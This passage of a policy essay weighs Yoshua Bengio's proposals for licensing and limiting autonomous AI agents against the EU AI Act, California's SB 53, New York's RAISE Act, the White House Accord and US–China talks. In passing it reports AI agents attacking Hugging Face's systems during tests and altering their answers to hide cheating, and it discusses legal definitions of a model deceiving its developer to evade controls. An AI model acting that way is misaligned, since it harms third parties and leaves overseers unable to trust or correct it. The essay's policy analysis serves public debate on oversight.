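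- Developers must monitor and report all security incidents, using a shared definition and a shared reporting system.
- Developers must carry liability insurance.
- International agreements should guarantee that AI is safe by design.

Insurance would make a developer pay for danger before an accident happens. If an insurer thinks a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, it will charge at least $100 million a year. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 0.1%, the premium could fall to $10 million, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to $90 million a year on them. This could work for a cyberattack on a bank, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity. Even in nuclear energy, one of the industries Bengio takes as a model, American law caps what companies must pay after an accident.

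Bengio therefore still wants licences, but he no longer cites autonomy as the reason to require them. His view of the danger has changed less. In September he told AFP, in an interview published by The Straits Times, that autonomous action was the central threat. He may have changed his proposals for practical reasons, since by 2026 a ban on agents beyond GPT-4 would have affected a large share of the world's software companies.

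One request from 2026 comes close to a limit on autonomy. On 13 October Bengio, Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that are good at hacking. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. A disconnected agent can still plan, but it cannot break into another company's systems or order stock for a shop. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) adds that, for connected models, the signatories would make a model's freedom to act depend on how well people can foresee whether its actions would open a security hole.

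Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He blames the incidents mainly on engineering failures and does not see them as signs of a threat to humanity's existence. Engineering failures would still be a reason for containment standards, whether or not the larger threat is real.

By late November Bengio was asking for something broader. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said the most urgent task was to stop the advance toward more capable systems that people may be unable to control, and he singled out the computing power companies use to train them. He left open what kind of regulation would do this. A limit on training would apply to both tools and agents.

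These are Bengio's own views. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, in which a large group of experts reviews the evidence for governments. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* points out, so citing it in support of licences or a prohibition would be a mistake.

### The laws

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of the rules considered here. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, as summarised in Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*, providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. They can follow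 a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

Providers must notify the European Commission of such a model but do not need its permission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

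Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt this, because they happened during tests, and the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Article 55 does cover risks from a model's development, so the Commission could try to act against a company that meant to sell the model later. But it cannot recall a model that the company has not yet released to anyone.

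California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what AI developers do internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their own models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

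The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on the deception clause. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating, which might qualify. His own demand for reports of all security incidents would have covered the attack.

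The fine for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which is too little to deter a company of Anthropic's size. Such a company may care more about bad publicity, or about lawsuits that cite its failure to follow its own plan.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature passed it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much closer to what Bengio wants.

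### The Accord and the talks with China

The US government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company could violate it, for example by dismissing its auditor, without breaking the law.

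Tamindir relays a Reuters report of 13 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit how outside evaluators could use the information they collected, only weeks after joining a voluntary programme to give those evaluators access. Some limits are reasonable, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But evaluators who are not allowed to warn a regulator can protect the public only if the company acts on what they find.

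American officials forced Anthropic to suspend two models that summer and also delayed testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. CNA reports that until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that they planned their next exchange by November. If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company, the channel could help Washington tell an accident from an attack. That could prevent a war, but the channel does not limit what either country builds.

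The table compares these measures with what Bengio has asked for since 2023.

| Measure | Licence before development | Limit on autonomy | Independent audit | Incident reporting | Power to stop a system | International reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Only human oversight of high-risk uses, not yet in force | The Commission can appoint experts | Yes | Yes, including recall | Any company selling in the EU |
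| California SB 53 | No | No | No, but developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Yes, within 15 days | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes, within 72 hours, from 2027 | No | None |
| White House Accord | No | No | Yes, but voluntary | No legal duty | No | Six American companies |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No | A channel between governments | No | Two countries |

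Incident reporting has advanced furthest, perhaps because it burdens developers least. None of these measures requires liability insurance or the pre-development licence that Bengio has wanted since 2023.

### Does anyone need permission because a system is autonomous?

None of the measures in the table requires permission because a system is autonomous, although several treat autonomy as a sign of danger. Under the AI Act and SB 53, autonomy can bring more paperwork. The AI Act lists a model's "level of autonomy" and its access to tools among the factors the Commission may consider when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. An autonomous model could therefore come under Article 55 even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

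The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, go a little further. People must be able to oversee these systems and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties depend on what a system is used for, so they mostly wouldn't apply to an agent that only ran a shop.

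Governments do require permission for autonomy in narrower fields. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most weapons that can choose their targets. California requires a company to get a permit before it tests self-driving cars on public roads, and a separate permit before it removes the safety driver. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Bengio once wanted almost the same system for AI agents, including the power to stop them. The system works for cars partly because an inspector can see whether anyone is at the wheel and because a car has one job, while a general-purpose agent's job may change every hour.

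In the United States, an agent may also need permission from a private company. Pattison and colleagues explain that website owners can forbid automated access in their terms of service and invoke a federal anti-hacking law against anyone who gets around their technical barriers. They see a standard emerging in Amazon's case against Perplexity that would require an agent to have the consent of both its user and the website's owner. Amazon could then let a customer shop on its site but forbid the customer from sending an agent to do it. Website owners use such barriers to protect their business and servers, and they have no reason to block an agent that endangers only other people.

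Pattison and colleagues argue that a website should limit a user's agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and in the least restrictive way. In return, agents would have to state their purpose and whom they act for, which is close to the accountability Bengio asked for in Singapore. Noam Kolt co-wrote both this proposal and Cohen and Bengio's 2024 paper on banning long-term planning agents. The two are compatible because an agent can dispute an unfair charge without planning years ahead.

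### Certificates for autonomy, or no full autonomy at all

Feng and colleagues propose regulating autonomy directly, through *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. A government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a private company would test the agent before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent access to a database, for example.

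The proposed test begins by letting the agent work alone. If it fails to reach a required score, a person helps a little more in each round, first by approving actions and later by giving advice, until it succeeds. If the required score is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone and 85% when a person approves its actions would be rated level 4, where the user is an approver. But the test measures how much help the agent needs, while the danger depends on how much it does without asking, so a careless agent that needed help but never asked for it could get a lower rating than a competent one.

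Products with several modes are also hard to certify. Claude Code let users skip permission requests long before auto mode became the default. A certificate based on the product's highest level of autonomy would not have changed when the default did, although the new default affected far more users. A certificate based only on the default would have missed the users who were already skipping permission requests.

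For a certificate to limit what developers build, a government would have to require it or reward developers for getting it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a reward for safety in general. Private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. This might attract careful companies, but the people Bengio worries about most would not apply for certification.

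Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They describe levels of increasing autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools or the next step, and at the highest, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code without human constraints. At each level they weigh benefits such as speed and convenience against risks to privacy, security and safety. They conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents and should make sure a human can intervene.

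"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that an agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do more damage through an ordinary mistake than one with access to neither. This argument does not depend on superintelligence or on agents wanting to survive. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing the warning with other systems.

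The officers in 1980 had independent information and a strong reason to doubt the alarm, while the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had little of either. The false alarm is therefore a good argument for keeping a human who can check the machine, but not for an approval button. Agents that write and run code were on sale by 2026, and a ban would have to specify which constraints keep such a product below the last level. Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the next year.

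### The fear of losing to China

The American government's main objection to restriction is that China would overtake the United States. Vesti.bg's *Идва ли COVID моментът за AI?* gives this as Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown. His administration's AI Action Plan also criticizes many international efforts for promoting burdensome rules or coming under the influence of Chinese companies.

Bengio wants developers to prove both that a system is safe to train and that it is safe to deploy. The objection is stronger against the first requirement, which would slow developers more in a race. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, American companies start training a new model every year, and a regulator takes three months to review each one. If the review comes after training, when work on the next model has already begun, every American model arrives three months late and the lead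 stays at five months. If companies must wait for the review before they can start training, the delays add up to nine months after three models, which is longer than the original lead.

China also restricts its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the government. These rules mainly address political content and would not stop a secret military project. But they show that a government can require approval before release and still have a competitive AI industry.

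Bengio rejects the objection altogether. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that neither country, and none of the companies, is ready to build such AI safely. Being first is worth little if the winner cannot control what it builds. He told the Security Council that the race results from choices and that "everyone loses" it. This is a good answer to someone who shares his view of the risk, but a government that thinks disaster unlikely will still prefer to win, like the optimist in Grace's game.

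Bengio's more practical answer is to negotiate with China. In written comments to a US advisory committee on AI, he argued that the first step should be talks on common standards for managing and monitoring AI risks. Each side would also promise not to use powerful AI for military attacks or to destabilise the other's government and economy. If the US fears losing to China, it has reason to want an agreement that slows both countries, even if it refuses to slow down alone. The chances of an agreement depend largely on whether each side could detect cheating, which the two governments can discuss in the September dialogue.

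Bengio has wavered on whether governments will act soon enough. In September he compared the moment to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and thought governments were getting close to acting quickly. On 8 October he wrote that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, and urged employees of the leading companies to leave. In November he used the pandemic comparison again, pointing out that countries had acted without waiting ten years for an international agreement. That point is in tension with his 2025 paper's claim that global coordination is the only solution, though national rules could come first and a treaty later.

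His own historical example suggests the treaty might take a long time. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.
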